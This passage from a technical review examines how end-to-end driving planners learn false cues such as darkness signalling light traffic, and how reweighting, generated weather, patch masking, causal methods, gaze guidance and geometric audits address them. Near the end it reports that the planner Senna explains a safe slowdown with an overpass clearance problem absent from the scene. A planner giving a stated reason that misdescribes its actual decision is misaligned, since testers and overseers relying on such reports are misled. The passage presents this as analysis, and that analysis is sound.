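Here *T*<sub>i</sub> is the set of labels on clip *i*, *n*<sub>t</sub> is the number of clips with label *t*, and *N* is presumably the total number of clips. The clips with the lowest weights are removed first.

This weight does not increase for rare combinations of common labels. In the worked example, the labels "bright", "dark", "heavy traffic" and "light traffic" each apply to 5,000 of the 10,000 recordings, so every recording has a weight of 1.41, including the 250 from busy nights. Brightness still matches traffic 95% of the time. To remove this correlation, developers have to count combinations of brightness and traffic instead of single labels.

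*What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) argues that repeating rare routes and varying the camera and weather settings has limited benefit in CARLA, because the locations stay fixed and the other road users behave alike. The planner can then learn rules that hold only at those locations. The paper's alternative is a program that generates new routes with different start points, end points and gaps between vehicles.

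### Varying the weather in training images

Editing training images can produce combinations of weather, lighting and traffic that a fleet rarely records. The simplest method is to apply filters at random. Darkening a random half of the images, for example, makes average brightness a weaker predictor of traffic. But darkening an image doesn't add lit headlights or street lamps, so a network can still use these to recognise real nights.

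Changing the data can also help when the original recordings contain no spurious correlation. *Learning Sidewalk Autopilot from Multi-Scale Imitation with Corrective Behavior Expansion* (2026) starts with recordings that have fixed lighting and little variety in weather, and uses a generative model to vary their appearance while keeping the geometry of the scene. This variation helps the model handle unfamiliar appearances rather than stopping it from learning a shortcut.

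NVIDIA's *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (Ren, Lu and colleagues, 2025) is probably the largest published trial of generated weather for training. The researchers drew the lanes, signs and road users of each recorded scene as a simple video, and a diffusion model generated realistic footage from it. A language model rewrote the scene's description for seven conditions: golden hour, morning, night, rain, snow, sun and fog. A vision-language model then checked the generated videos for visible flaws, and the researchers discarded 3% of the videos.

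The first test of the altered footage was on lane-marking detection. The table gives F1 scores for a detector trained on 2,000 real clips, either alone or with 2,000 altered clips added.

| Training data | All test clips | Rain | Fog | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real clips only | 0.532 | 0.458 | 0.524 | 0.547 |
| Real and filtered clips | 0.546 | 0.483 | 0.551 | 0.558 |
| Real and generated clips | 0.566 | 0.506 | 0.572 | 0.581 |

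Filters that imitate rain, fog and night achieved about half of the improvement in rain and fog, and a third at night. These results measure how well a model recognises the road in poor conditions, not whether it uses the weather to predict traffic.

Ren and colleagues also trained a planner that receives nine frames from a front camera. With 30,000 real clips, adding three generated clips for each real one lowered its minADE over 5 seconds from 1.307 to 1.183 metres, or 9.5%. With 135,000 real clips, the error fell from 1.026 to 0.976 metres, or 4.9%. They balanced the test clips by driving scenario and did not report the planner's error separately for each type of weather. The improvement could come from weaker shortcuts, better recognition of the road, or more varied images.

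A smaller experiment suggests that relatively few generated clips can change how a planner handles a rare situation. The researchers generated 3,000 clips of sharp left turns and of scenes with vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians, in varied weather. These made up at most 2% of the training data. The planner's error fell from 0.774 to 0.692 metres in the scenes with vulnerable road users and from 1.269 to 1.186 metres in the turns, while its overall error hardly changed. Generated clips of busy nights might also reduce error mainly in those scenes, but the researchers did not test them separately.

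### Why busy nights help more than ordinary nights

In the worked example, collecting more night recordings would not remove the false link, although an engineer might try this after finding that a planner does badly at night.

| Training data | Dark, heavy traffic | Dark, light traffic | Share of dark recordings with heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original recordings | 250 | 4,750 | 5% |
| 5,000 ordinary night recordings added | 500 | 9,500 | 5% |
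| Every busy day also re-rendered as night | 5,000 | 4,750 | 51% |

Ordinary night recordings link darkness with little traffic, because most streets are quiet at night. Re-rendering busy daytime scenes as night removes this link, so the planner has to use the vehicles it detects. Removing the link in daylight as well would require re-rendering quiet night scenes as day. Drive&Gen's training videos could not have this effect because they kept their original lighting and weather.

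More training data from ordinary nights can still help indirectly. If the planner learns to detect vehicles better in the dark, its estimate of traffic may become more reliable than the false cue. In the worked example, that estimate would have to be right more than 95% of the time at night.

Cosmos-Drive-Dreams weakens the link but does not remove it, because each new description changes either the time of day or the weather. In Ren and colleagues' example, the rainy, snowy and foggy versions of a night drive are all still set at night. If the sunny version is in daylight, a night recording has four dark versions out of seven, while a daytime recording has only one. In the worked example, brightness would then match traffic in 69% of the generated clips, compared with 95% of the originals and 50% if the light were chosen at random.

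With one generated clip for each real one, brightness would match traffic in 82% of the combined data. Since the planner's estimate of traffic is right 90% of the time, the best classifier would now follow the estimate rather than brightness. This calculation assumes the network cannot tell generated video from real video. If it can, it may learn to ignore brightness in generated clips and keep using it in real ones.

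Ning and colleagues warn that if adding generated rain to a scene also alters lanes or vehicles, the recorded driving is no longer a valid training target. Even if everything stays in place, a speed recorded on a dry road can be the wrong target for rain, and it can be the wrong standard in a test for the same reason.

Suppose 5% of the real clips are rainy, and people drive at 45 km/h in them and at 50 km/h otherwise. An engineer adds one generated clip per real clip, and a seventh of the generated clips are rainy. Most clips with a wet road now show a car at its dry-road speed. A planner trained with squared error would drive at about 48.5 km/h in rain, so the generated clips would have removed most of the slowdown. To avoid this, the engineer would need to slow the recorded path as well as change the picture, or use rainy recordings to teach speed.

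### Hiding part of the image

Some remedies leave the recordings unchanged and limit what the planner receives from each image. In *See Less, Drive Better*, Mallak, Aasi and colleagues (2026) started from a planner that uses BLIP-2, the pretrained network that did best in the VISTA tests. BLIP-2 represents each image patch as a list of numbers. Because each list includes information from all the other patches, the lists overlap considerably, and 17 of 64 principal components (independent directions of variation) account for 90% of their variance.

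The researchers suspected that this repetition encourages a planner to learn false cues, so they set the features of a random half of the patches to zero in every frame, keeping each patch in its original position. A planner trained this way cannot depend on any particular patch. It also runs faster, because BLIP-2 describes only half the patches. The paper reports a speed-up of 2.4 times, but its timings, about 2.19 and 1.13 seconds per decision, give 1.9.

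They trained the planners in VISTA on rural roads on dry summer days, then tested them in 14 other environments. Each score below is the average percentage of a roughly 20-second episode that the car completed before its first failure.

| Test environment, with cars | All patches | Half the patches |
|---|---|---|
| Rural, night | 89 | 92 |
| Rural, winter snow | 96 | 99 |
| Urban, dry day | 62 | 82 |
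| Urban, rain | 81 | 83 |
| Urban, night | 78 | 87 |
| Average of all 14 environments | 84.2 | 90.4 |

The largest gains came in the city on dry days, where neither the weather nor the light differed from training. The two such environments, one with cars and one with animals, account for about two-fifths of the total gain. The average gain in the other 12 environments was about 4 points. Each score comes from 100 episodes, so a difference of two or three points in a single environment may be due to chance.

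Mallak and colleagues tested nine versions of the method, and eight did better than the planner with all patches. But keeping fewer patches had no consistent effect. One version scored 79.5% with 70% of the patches, 88.0% with 50% and 89.7% with 30%, while another scored 89.7%, 87.6% and 87.5% at the same levels.

The training data contained only dry days, so the experiment did not test a shortcut based on weather or daylight. These results, like the gains from pretrained features in VISTA, concern unfamiliar surroundings.

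Hiding patches at random would probably do little to remove a false link between darkness and traffic. Darkness affects the whole image, so half the patches are more than enough to distinguish day from night. A distant car may occupy only one or two patches. If hiding them makes traffic harder to judge, the planner could learn to rely more on darkness. Because the patches overlap, the remaining ones may still contain some information about the car, which limits this loss.

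A local cue is easier to remove than darkness, which affects the whole image and so cannot be cropped out. An engineer who knew about the icons in the *AutoFocus-IL* experiment could crop them out, because they lie along the top edge of the image.

Mallak and colleagues also changed the remaining features by replacing those of common objects with those of plausible alternatives, such as a house instead of a tree, and then trained the planner a little further. This raised the score by an average of 1.7%, excluding environments where it was already at least 98%. In the city with cars, performance rose by 4.39% in rain but fell by 1.16% on dry days.

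Another remedy is to replace the image with a more abstract description. One planner in the comparison received features for segmented regions of the image. It averaged only 47% in the unfamiliar environments, compared with 55% for a network trained without pretrained features. In its training conditions, it scored only 72%. Mallak and colleagues suggest that the segmentation missed parts of the image.

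Engineers could also remove the image and give the planner only a map and a list of detected vehicles, but they would then need a separate input for whether the road is wet.

### Giving the model a weather estimate

A trajectory-prediction model can receive an explicit estimate of the weather. Xia, Nino and colleagues, in *SWIFT*, extended Trajectron++, an earlier model that represents road users and their interactions as a graph. Their model also processes camera images and uses them to estimate the probabilities of four conditions: sun, snow, rain and night. It uses this estimate *w* twice, first to choose among 25 possible intentions *z* (such as turning left), then to predict the path *y* from the past tracks *x*:

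$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_{z}p(y\mid x,z,w)\,p(z\mid x,w)$$

The model can thus learn that drivers slow down in rain or avoid the part of a road where snow has collected.

Xia and colleagues trained and tested the model on Ithaca365, a dataset of repeated drives along one 15-kilometre route. They used eight drives in each condition, training on three-quarters of each drive and testing on the rest. The table gives the average displacement error (ADE) over 4 seconds.

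| Condition | Trajectron++ | SWIFT | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 0.993 m | 0.765 m | 23% |
| Rain | 1.002 m | 0.759 m | 24% |
| Night | 0.935 m | 0.722 m | 23% |
| Sun | 0.889 m | 0.666 m | 25% |

SWIFT was more accurate than Trajectron++ in every condition, but its advantage was no larger in bad weather than in sunshine. Its error was 15% higher in snow than in sun, compared with 12% higher for Trajectron++. Xia and colleagues call SWIFT robust to bad weather, which is true of its absolute error but not of the relative difference in its error between conditions.

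They also added the components one at a time. Camera images lowered the error from 0.956 to 0.925 metres, and the weather estimate lowered it further to 0.771, the largest single improvement. Some of that improvement may come from training the network to recognise weather, which changes how it processes images and could improve its predictions even if it made no use of the estimate. Comparing the full model with one that learns to classify weather but does not use the result in its predictions would separate these effects.

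The weather estimate can also make a shortcut easier to learn. An ordinary network has to extract darkness from the image before using it as a cue, whereas SWIFT receives it as a number from a classifier that recognises night correctly 97.6% of the time. If darkness matched light traffic in 95% of recordings, as in the worked example, and the classifier were equally accurate by day, its output would match traffic about 93% of the time. This exceeds the 90% accuracy of the estimate based on detected vehicles, so training would still favour the shortcut.

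Ithaca365 reduces one source of spurious correlation because the cars drove the same route in every condition, so snow does not indicate a particular town. But night drives may still have met less traffic, and the test sections come from the same drives as the training sections. A model that had learned to associate night with empty roads would therefore probably do well on the test sections. The four categories also omit rainy nights, when rain is a reason to slow down but darkness may be a false cue for an empty road.

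Researchers could test for such a shortcut by giving SWIFT a busy daytime scene and changing only the weather estimate to "night". If the predicted cars sped up, the model would probably be using the estimate as a sign of light traffic. If the classifier had mistaken a snowy road for a dry one, correcting the estimate to "snow" should slow the predicted cars down.

A measure of road grip would be a safer input than a weather category, because darkness alone does not make a road slippery. SceneFactory's planner received the depth of water on the road as an input of this kind. But a planner can still infer from water depth that it has been raining. If wet roads usually had little traffic in the training data, engineers would also have to add or re-render busy wet scenes in which drivers brake as people do on wet roads.

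## Trials of remedies that change training, and audits of trained planners

If engineers leave the recordings and inputs unchanged, the false link between darkness and empty roads stays in the data, and ordinary training still rewards a planner for using it. A new training procedure can help only if it uses other information about which cues are false. Researchers have looked for this information in the planner's internal features, human drivers' eye movements, a vision-language model's answers and the geometry of the road. They tested most of these methods on false cues such as a roadside object or an icon drawn on the image, and they tested none with a real planner on weather or light alone.

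### How CausalVAD subtracts typical contexts

*CausalVAD*, published in March 2026, modifies the end-to-end planner VAD. VAD combines images from several cameras into a view from above, then summarises the scene in queries. Each query is a list of numbers that describes one object, map element or road user. VAD uses the object and map queries to predict how other road users will move, and then plans the car's path.

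The causal graph follows this flow of information and contains three kinds of confounding. Pedestrians and pushchairs often appear together, so the planner may recognise a pedestrian by the pushchair. The object and map queries come from the same bird's-eye view, which makes it hard to learn whether a car slows for other cars or for the layout of the road. The planning stage has the same difficulty and may learn to slow down at every intersection.

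Backdoor adjustment would average over the confounder, but nobody has measured it here. The researchers use a substitute:

1. They run a trained VAD once over all the training recordings and collect its queries.
2. A clustering algorithm groups similar queries. The centres of the groups form a dictionary of typical contexts, with 10 for objects, 3 for map elements and 6 for the movements of road users.
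3. They add new modules to VAD and train the whole network from scratch, keeping the dictionary fixed.
4. For each query, a module estimates the part that the dictionary can reproduce and subtracts some of it.

For a query *S*, the subtraction is

$$S_{\text{clean}}=S-G\otimes C$$

where *C* is the part reproduced from the dictionary, *G* is a gate between 0 and 1 for each number in the query, and ⊗ multiplies the two lists number by number. A similar subtraction corrects the scores by which the planner classifies objects and map elements.

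For instance, most cars in straight lanes keep going straight, so the lane may dominate the query for a bus that is starting to cut in. Subtracting the "straight lane" context should make the bus's sideways movement stand out.

The mathematical argument for the subtraction has a gap. It assumes that the network's score for an object is the sum of a causal part and a part due to the context *z*. The supplement gives the same formula for the output of an ordinary network as for the result of backdoor adjustment, so by its own equations an ordinary network would need no correction. The argument works better if the two differ as follows:

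$$\text{ordinary: }\phi_{\text{causal}}(s)+\mathbb{E}[\phi_{\text{spur}}(z)\mid s]\qquad\text{adjusted: }\phi_{\text{causal}}(s)+\mathbb{E}[\phi_{\text{spur}}(z)]$$

The ordinary network averages over the contexts that usually accompany an object, while the adjustment averages over all contexts. Subtracting the first average leaves the causal part, which differs from the adjusted score only by a constant for each class. The researchers describe the method as an approximation of backdoor adjustment and do not claim to prove that it finds causes.

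A more practical problem is that the training loss is the same as VAD's. The network learns the gates only by reducing its error on the recordings, so training penalises a false cue only when the cue raises that error. In the worked example, where brightness matches traffic in 95% of recordings, a gate that removed brightness would raise the error from 5% to 10%, so training would leave brightness in. The researchers argue that the fixed dictionary forces the queries away from spurious directions, but the network can also reduce its error by subtracting less.

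### Whether the learned contexts include weather

The researchers chose the sizes of the dictionary to match the 10 object classes and 3 map-element classes in the nuScenes dataset, and the 6 alternative paths that the model predicts for each road user. With ten groups for ten classes, the object contexts probably correspond to cars, pedestrians, barriers and so on, which leaves little room for separate groups of cars by day and cars by night.

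Darkness could still influence the groups, since the queries come from camera images. Counting how many queries from night recordings fall into each group would be a simple check. If the shares matched those for daytime recordings, the dictionary would contain no context specific to night. *CausalVAD* does not report these counts.

Even a "night" group might not help, because the dictionary comes from one network and the planner that uses it is another, trained from scratch. Two networks can represent the same thing with different numbers, so the planner would have to learn what each context stands for, again only by reducing its error on the recordings.

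According to the supplement, the method covers the possible contexts more densely than changing the weather in training images, because it works on internal features. The reported experiments do not test this claim. A direct test would be to train one planner with the dictionary and another on re-rendered busy nights, then compare them on real busy nights.

### Standard, biased and noisy tests

In an open-loop test on ordinary nuScenes recordings, the method lowered the average position error of VAD-tiny, the smaller version of VAD, from 0.74 to 0.54 metres, and the collision rate from 0.44% to 0.11%. *CausalVAD* describes 0.54 metres as the lowest error of all the methods compared, but its own table gives 0.34 metres for a planner called ORION.

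One would not expect this improvement from removing a shortcut, since giving up brightness in the worked example made the classifier worse on ordinary recordings. At least part of CausalVAD's gain probably comes from somewhere else. The new modules add 4.7 million parameters, and the planner's object detection score also rises from 27.4 to 30.5. The researchers varied the number of contexts and the clustering algorithm, and even a dictionary half the size gave an error of 0.58 metres. Replacing the contexts with random numbers would be more informative.

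The biased test relied on an imbalance in nuScenes, where about 75% of scenes show driving straight ahead. VAD-tiny's error rose from 0.75 metres on straight stretches to 1.07 in turns, and CausalVAD's rose from 0.55 to 0.69. CausalVAD's collision rate in turns was about a third lower than VAD-tiny's (0.19% against 0.29%), while its overall rate was three quarters lower. Most of the gain in safety therefore came from straight driving, which the training data already covered well. The test also concerns a rare manoeuvre, so it gives little evidence about false links between two things that are each common.

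In the noisy test, the researchers gave the planner a wrong value for its own speed.

| Speed given to the planner | VAD-tiny error | CausalVAD error | Increase over own normal error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.74 m | 0.54 m | – |
| Half the true speed | 3.80 m | 2.84 m | 5.1 and 5.3 times |
| 1.5 times the true speed | 4.08 m | 3.26 m | 5.5 and 6.0 times |
| Zero | 6.94 m | 4.80 m | 9.4 and 8.9 times |
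| 100 m/s | 18.31 m | 6.01 m | 24.7 and 11.1 times |

CausalVAD had a smaller error than the VAD-tiny baseline in every test, but relative to each model's normal error, it was clearly more robust only at the unrealistic speed of 100 metres per second. Speed is also a poor example of a false cue, because a car's current speed does limit where it can be in three seconds. According to the supplement, the baseline has no inputs about the car's own state, which is hard to reconcile with its strong response to the wrong speed.

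Adding noise to the internal map queries gives better evidence. At the highest noise level, VAD-tiny's error rose from 0.74 to 2.35 metres, while CausalVAD's rose only from 0.54 to 0.86. CausalVAD evidently depended less on the exact content of those queries. The test does not show whether it had stopped using false cues in them, because the noise affects true and false cues alike.

The researchers also ran the planner in two simulators without further training. In Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark based on CARLA, it completed 19.4% of routes successfully, compared with 14.2% for VAD-tiny and 48.6% for DriveMoE, a planner designed for closed-loop driving. Bench2Drive includes varied weather, but the researchers do not break down the results by weather or light.

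### Subtracting a prediction made without the past path

Two earlier methods for trajectory prediction use related ideas. In their 2021 work on pedestrians, Chen and colleagues subtract a prediction rather than a context. Their model first predicts a person's path from the past path *x* and the surroundings *e*. It then predicts again with the features of the past path set to zero, which stands for walking straight on at a steady speed. The final prediction is the difference:

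$$\hat{Y}_{\text{causal}}=F(x,e)-F(0,e)$$

The second term should contain whatever can be predicted from the surroundings alone, such as "people turn left here". The subtraction is part of training, which compares the difference with the recorded path.

Chen and colleagues added this step to two existing models and tested them on the ETH-UCY data, holding out each of the five places in turn. The average displacement error of the closest of 20 predicted paths fell from 0.47 to 0.40 metres for one model and from 0.45 to 0.43 for the other. The first model's originally published error was 0.43 metres, lower than in the rerun by Chen and colleagues, and the gain over that figure is only 0.03 metres. Replacing the zeros with an average or random past path also reduced the error, to 0.44 and 0.42 metres. The extra prediction increased the slower model's computing time by about 2%.

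The subtraction can remove only some kinds of shortcut. Suppose a model predicts distance from a driver's past speed *x* and from darkness *d*, which is 1 at night and 0 by day:

$$F(x,d)=ax+bd+cxd,\qquad F(x,d)-F(0,d)=ax+cxd$$

The subtraction removes the term *bd* but leaves *cxd*. It cancels a learned rule that everyone drives 10 km/h faster in the dark, but a network trained on the difference can still learn that everyone drives 20% faster.

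The method also removes real effects as well as false ones. If *d* stood for a wet road, the subtraction would remove a fixed slowdown in rain, just as it removes a fixed speed-up in the dark.

In the experiment with a planted noise reading, this method did no better than standard training at the highest strength. One likely reason is that the reading was attached to the past positions, which the subtraction is designed to keep. Daylight would more naturally belong to the surroundings, but Chen and colleagues did not test changes in weather or light. In their main experiments, the surroundings consisted only of other pedestrians, without images, and all the tests were open-loop.

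### Separating features into causal and spurious

Pourkeshavarz, Zhang and Rasouli (2024), in *CaDeT*, divide the model's features into two groups during training. (Their method is unrelated to the planner audit CADET, despite the name.) The model represents road users and lanes as a graph that changes over time. For each road user it computes two sets of attention weights, which determine how much each neighbour contributes:

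$$\alpha_{C}=\operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{qk^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right),\qquad \alpha_{S}=\operatorname{softmax}\!\left(-\frac{qk^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here *q* describes the road user, *k* describes the neighbours, and *d* is the number of features. Softmax turns scores into positive weights that add up to 1. For two neighbours with scores of 2 and 0, the causal weights are 0.88 and 0.12, and the spurious weights are 0.12 and 0.88. A neighbour with a large causal weight therefore has a small spurious weight.

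The model then alters the spurious features. It measures how much their averages and spreads vary within a batch of training examples, and draws new values from that range so that the altered features stay realistic. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}+\lambda\,\operatorname{Var}_{I}\big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{hol}}\mid do(P_S=I)\big)$$

where the first term is the error using the causal features alone, and the second is the variation in the error as the spurious features *P*<sub>S</sub> take on different values *I*. In use, the model predicts from the causal features only.

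Only the recordings determine which features count as causal. Training adjusts the attention weights to reduce the error, so a false cue that predicts well can get a high causal weight. The model would then keep the cue and never alter it. In the worked example, brightness would probably be treated as causal.

The most relevant test used Waymo recordings in which people had labelled the road users that influenced the automated car. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues removed all the other road users, which should make no difference to a model's predictions. Their model was less sensitive to the removal than the other models tested. Its average error rose from 0.312 to 0.327 metres. The error in a given scene rose or fell by 0.026 metres on average, compared with 0.075 metres for MTR, the most robust of the others.

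They also trained on recordings from Miami, Pittsburgh and Austin and tested in other cities. Their model's error was 0.638 metres, compared with 0.897 for Forecast-MAE. But their model had a higher error in the ordinary test, 0.713 metres, so the unfamiliar cities may have been easier for it. The figures for a third test, which made small hostile changes to the past tracks, cannot all be right. The average error rose by 0.140 metres, but the reported mean absolute change per scene is 0.087 metres, and an average of absolute changes cannot be smaller than the change in the average.

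The model receives tracks and maps but no images, so it could not have learned a shortcut from how the sky looked. All the tests were open-loop, and none separated recordings by weather or light.

### Guiding attention with human gaze

People tend to look at what matters for their next action, so their recorded gaze contains information that their recorded actions lack. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, used a tracker mounted under the monitor to record the eye movements of people driving in CARLA. They collected 200 driving demonstrations, 20 for each of ten tasks, totaling 71 minutes.

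For each image, a program marks the places where the driver looked, with weaker and broader marks for the moments just before and after. The training loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{BC}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{GP}$$

where the first term is the usual imitation error. The second is the squared difference between the gaze map and a map of where the network's last image-processing layer is most active. The planner needs no gaze data when it drives.

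In closed-loop tests, Banayeeanzade and colleagues report improvements over plain imitation of 8.2% on familiar routes and 8.5% on new ones. These figures are apparently percentage points of the CARLA driving score, which combines progress along the route with penalties for collisions and other faults. The new routes also had different combinations of weather and lighting. Of the attention experiments, this one comes closest to testing changed weather, but its results can't separate the effects of route, weather and lighting because all three changed together.

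They tested a planted false cue only in Atari games, by printing the previous action on the screen as de Haan and colleagues had done. Gaze guidance raised the score over plain imitation by an average of 27.1% in the marked games and 13.0% in the unmarked ones, which suggests that it reduced reliance on the printed action. Some reliance remained, since the mark still lowered the guided network's score. In Qbert, the score fell by 58% for plain imitation and 37% for the guided network. In DemonAttack, the losses were 64% and 61%.

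The method provably makes the planner ignore false cues if those cues do not affect where the expert looks and the gaze map contains everything the planner needs from the image. Banayeeanzade and colleagues acknowledge that neither condition holds exactly in practice. Darkness is especially likely to violate the first, since a driver at night may watch the patch of road lit by the headlights or the lights of other cars.

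### Guiding attention with a vision-language model

*AutoFocus-IL* replaces the eye tracker with a vision-language model. The model examines 25 frames from a demonstration, describes the task and lists objects that might appear. A detector finds and tracks these objects. The model then receives a frame, the tracked objects and the expert's action, and selects the objects that matter for that action. It would normally select a pedestrian on the road but not one on the pavement. Training penalises activity in the planner's image features away from the selected objects.

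The researchers tested the planner closed-loop in Bench2Drive, with and without icons along the top of the image. A red circle imitated a brake light, and an arrow's direction showed the previous steering and its thickness showed the throttle. The table shows average driving scores out of 100.

| Routes | Plain imitation, no icons | AutoFocus-IL, no icons | AutoFocus-IL, icons |
|---|---|---|---|
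| Familiar | 47.8 | 62.4 | 44.7 |
| New | 12.2 | 30.2 | 26.8 |

With the icons, AutoFocus-IL still had the best average score of the methods compared, including several that use human gaze. But on familiar routes the icons lowered its score by 17.6 points, to below that of plain imitation on clean images. The 3.4-point drop on new routes could be due to chance, since each score comes from only 20 drives and has a standard error of about 3 points.

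The icons lie well away from any car or pedestrian, so the penalty should have suppressed them. Some harm remained, possibly because each unit in a late layer draws on a wide area of the image, which lets information about an icon reach features located on the road.

Darkness is harder to suppress in this way. *AutoFocus-IL* gives a cloud as an example of something that should receive little attention, and the method might well stop a planner from attending to the sky. But the selected objects are dark at night too, so a planner that attends only to the car in front still receives dim bodywork and bright tail lights, which indicate the time of day well enough for it to use the shortcut.

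Guided attention could remove a cue that the planner needs in rain. A wet road surface is not a separate object, so a detector would not put a box around it. If the vision-language model selects the cars and pedestrians, training penalises attention to the puddles between them. The published results are not broken down by weather, so they do not show whether this happens.

### Auditing a finished planner with geometry

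*CADET*, an audit published in 2026, looks for false cues in a trained planner without changing its training. It starts from the premise that two common ways of finding such cues fail when a false link holds everywhere. One measures how much the plan changes when an object is removed, but a planner may respond as strongly to a roadside mailbox as to the car ahead. The other, like invariant training, looks for cues whose influence varies between cities or kinds of weather. If experts happened to brake near mailboxes in every city and in all weather, this method could not distinguish the mailbox from a true cause.

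The researchers conclude that training statistics alone cannot separate true causes from such links. This is correct if the link has no exceptions or if nobody has measured the true cause accurately, but otherwise it is too strong. In the worked example, adjusting for the true traffic density removed all of the apparent effect of brightness, while adjusting for the planner's estimate of traffic removed only part of it. Most fleets probably have only such an estimate.

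The audit obtains its outside information from geometry:

1. The program removes one detected object from the planner's internal list, plans again, and measures the change in the path. Dividing this by the largest change for any object in the scene gives the influence *I*.
2. It calculates how plausible it is that the object could affect the car, from its position, speed and type.
3. It flags objects that have a strong influence but a low plausibility.
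4. To repair the plan, it removes all flagged objects and plans once more.

The plausibility ρ and the final score are

$$\rho=c\,\max(\pi,\tau)\,\omega,\qquad \mathrm{PCR}=I\,(1-\rho)\,(1+\lambda\sigma)$$

where *c* is the detector's confidence, π the overlap with the car's intended path, τ the urgency of a possible collision and ω a weight for the type of object. The term σ measures how much the object's influence varies between conditions such as weather and time of day, and λ sets its importance. The program flags an object if the score exceeds 0.5, but never if ρ is at least 0.6.

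The researchers first tried this on 400 artificial scenes with a simple mock planner that they had programmed to brake for mailboxes everywhere and for billboards in sunshine. The audit found 89% of the cases in which the planner relied on such an object, and 95% of its flags were correct. The test for varying influence found only 20% of these cases, and 11% of its flags were correct. It missed the mailboxes and wrongly flagged real causes whose effect depended on conditions, such as pedestrians for whom the planner braked earlier at night.

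They also found that a stability test can overstate a repair's benefit. If a program deletes all implausible objects and the tester then checks stability by deleting the same objects, nothing changes and the score is a perfect 1.00. They therefore tested stability by adding a new irrelevant object to each scene. The mock planner scored 0.82 on this test before the repair and 0.97 after it.

### What the audit found in a real planner

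The researchers then audited the planner SparseDrive on 81 moments from nuScenes and found that it responded mostly to physically relevant road users. Removing a relevant road user changed the plan by an average of 4.6% of its original size, while removing an irrelevant one changed it by 0.5%.

*CADET* also reports that the most influential irrelevant road user in each scene changed the plan by 0.048 on average, about as much as a typical relevant one. This comparison exaggerates the problem because each scene had around 40 irrelevant road users, and the largest of 40 values will usually be well above their average even if all the differences are noise. Comparing the largest irrelevant influence with the largest relevant one would be fairer.

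Removing the flagged objects raised the average position error from 0.89 to 0.96 metres and the collision rate from 0% to 0.08%. It also raised the stability score from 0.887 to 0.896, but on the kind of test that favours the repair. The researchers take the small change in position error as evidence that open-loop scores do not measure reliance on false cues. They may be right, but the figures are also no evidence that the repaired planner drives better. Only a closed-loop test could show that, and the researchers leave one to future work.

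### Whether such an audit can handle weather

*CADET* lists weather among the confounders in its causal graph, but its program scores one object at a time, and darkness is not an object with a position, speed or time to collision. If the program removes a parked car from a night scene, the features of the other objects still carry the information that it is dark. The plan may hardly change, and the audit would find no reliance on darkness even in a planner that used it heavily. *CADET* leaves shortcuts that are spread thinly over many objects to future work.

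Only one term in the score, σ, involves weather. It requires repeated measurements of the same object in different conditions, so it did not contribute to the results on the artificial scenes. It was active only in a separate test with 2,000 artificial road users whose values the researchers had chosen, where it raised the share of condition-dependent false cues found from 19% to 77%. The term would identify an object whose influence changes with the weather, but not a model's reliance on the weather itself.

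The benchmark also scores whether the plan stays the same under changes that should not affect it, such as day to night. The reported scores are at least 0.99, but they come from mock planners that work from lists of objects and have no camera.

Bad weather could make the repair dangerous. The plausibility ρ is multiplied by the detector's confidence, which tends to fall in fog or darkness. Suppose a car is directly ahead, and the planner relies on it more than on anything else, so that *I* is 1. With a weight of 1, full overlap with the path and a confidence of 0.9, ρ is 0.9 and the program protects the car. If fog lowers the confidence to 0.3, ρ is 0.3 and the score is at least 0.7. The program would delete the car from the scene, and the planner might drive into it. A safer version would leave confidence out of the plausibility, because an obstacle is just as solid when it is hard to see.

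The idea of using physics as outside information could still apply to weather. It supports re-rendering a busy afternoon as night to test whether the planner speeds up, because darkness gives no physical reason to go faster. For a wet road, a tester could calculate the highest safe speed from the friction and the gap ahead, and treat anything faster as a fault.

### Planners that state their reasons

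Some planners use a vision-language model to explain their decisions in words. These explanations are also model outputs, and training can make them match the explanations in the data without making them describe how the model chose the path. A planner that speeds up because it is dark may therefore give a different reason.

*CausalVAD* describes a scene in which a vehicle cuts in ahead of a car driven by the planner Senna. Senna slows down safely, but its explanation cites low clearance under an overpass, a problem that does not exist in the scene. A tester who checked only the path would have missed this error, and the explanation alone would have been misleading. This single scene was chosen to make a point, so it does not indicate how often explanations are wrong.

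In the accompanying open-loop results on nuScenes, the planners that produce explanations had collision rates of 0.18% (Senna), 0.37% (ORION) and 0.94% (OmniDrive). The other planners ranged from 0.08% to 0.61%. These results do not suggest that planners that produce explanations are generally safer or less safe than others. The rates are not broken down by weather or light.

A language model's reasons can be useful even if they don't faithfully explain a planner's decisions. *AutoFocus-IL* prompts a vision-language model to select the objects that would explain a human expert's action, then uses the answers in training. The improvement in driving scores suggests that many of the answers were good enough to help. However, the model is given the expert's action, so it can produce a plausible reason for almost any action. For example, if the expert slows down because the road is wet, the model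 may select a parked van, because it can only select objects.

A tester can check a planner's stated reason by changing the thing it mentions. If a planner writes that it is slowing down for a queue, the tester re-renders the scene without the queue and runs the planner again. If the planner still slows down, the queue was probably not the cause. For the shortcut based on darkness, the most revealing explanation might be one that describes the scene falsely, such as reporting an empty road when the planner has already detected a queue of cars.
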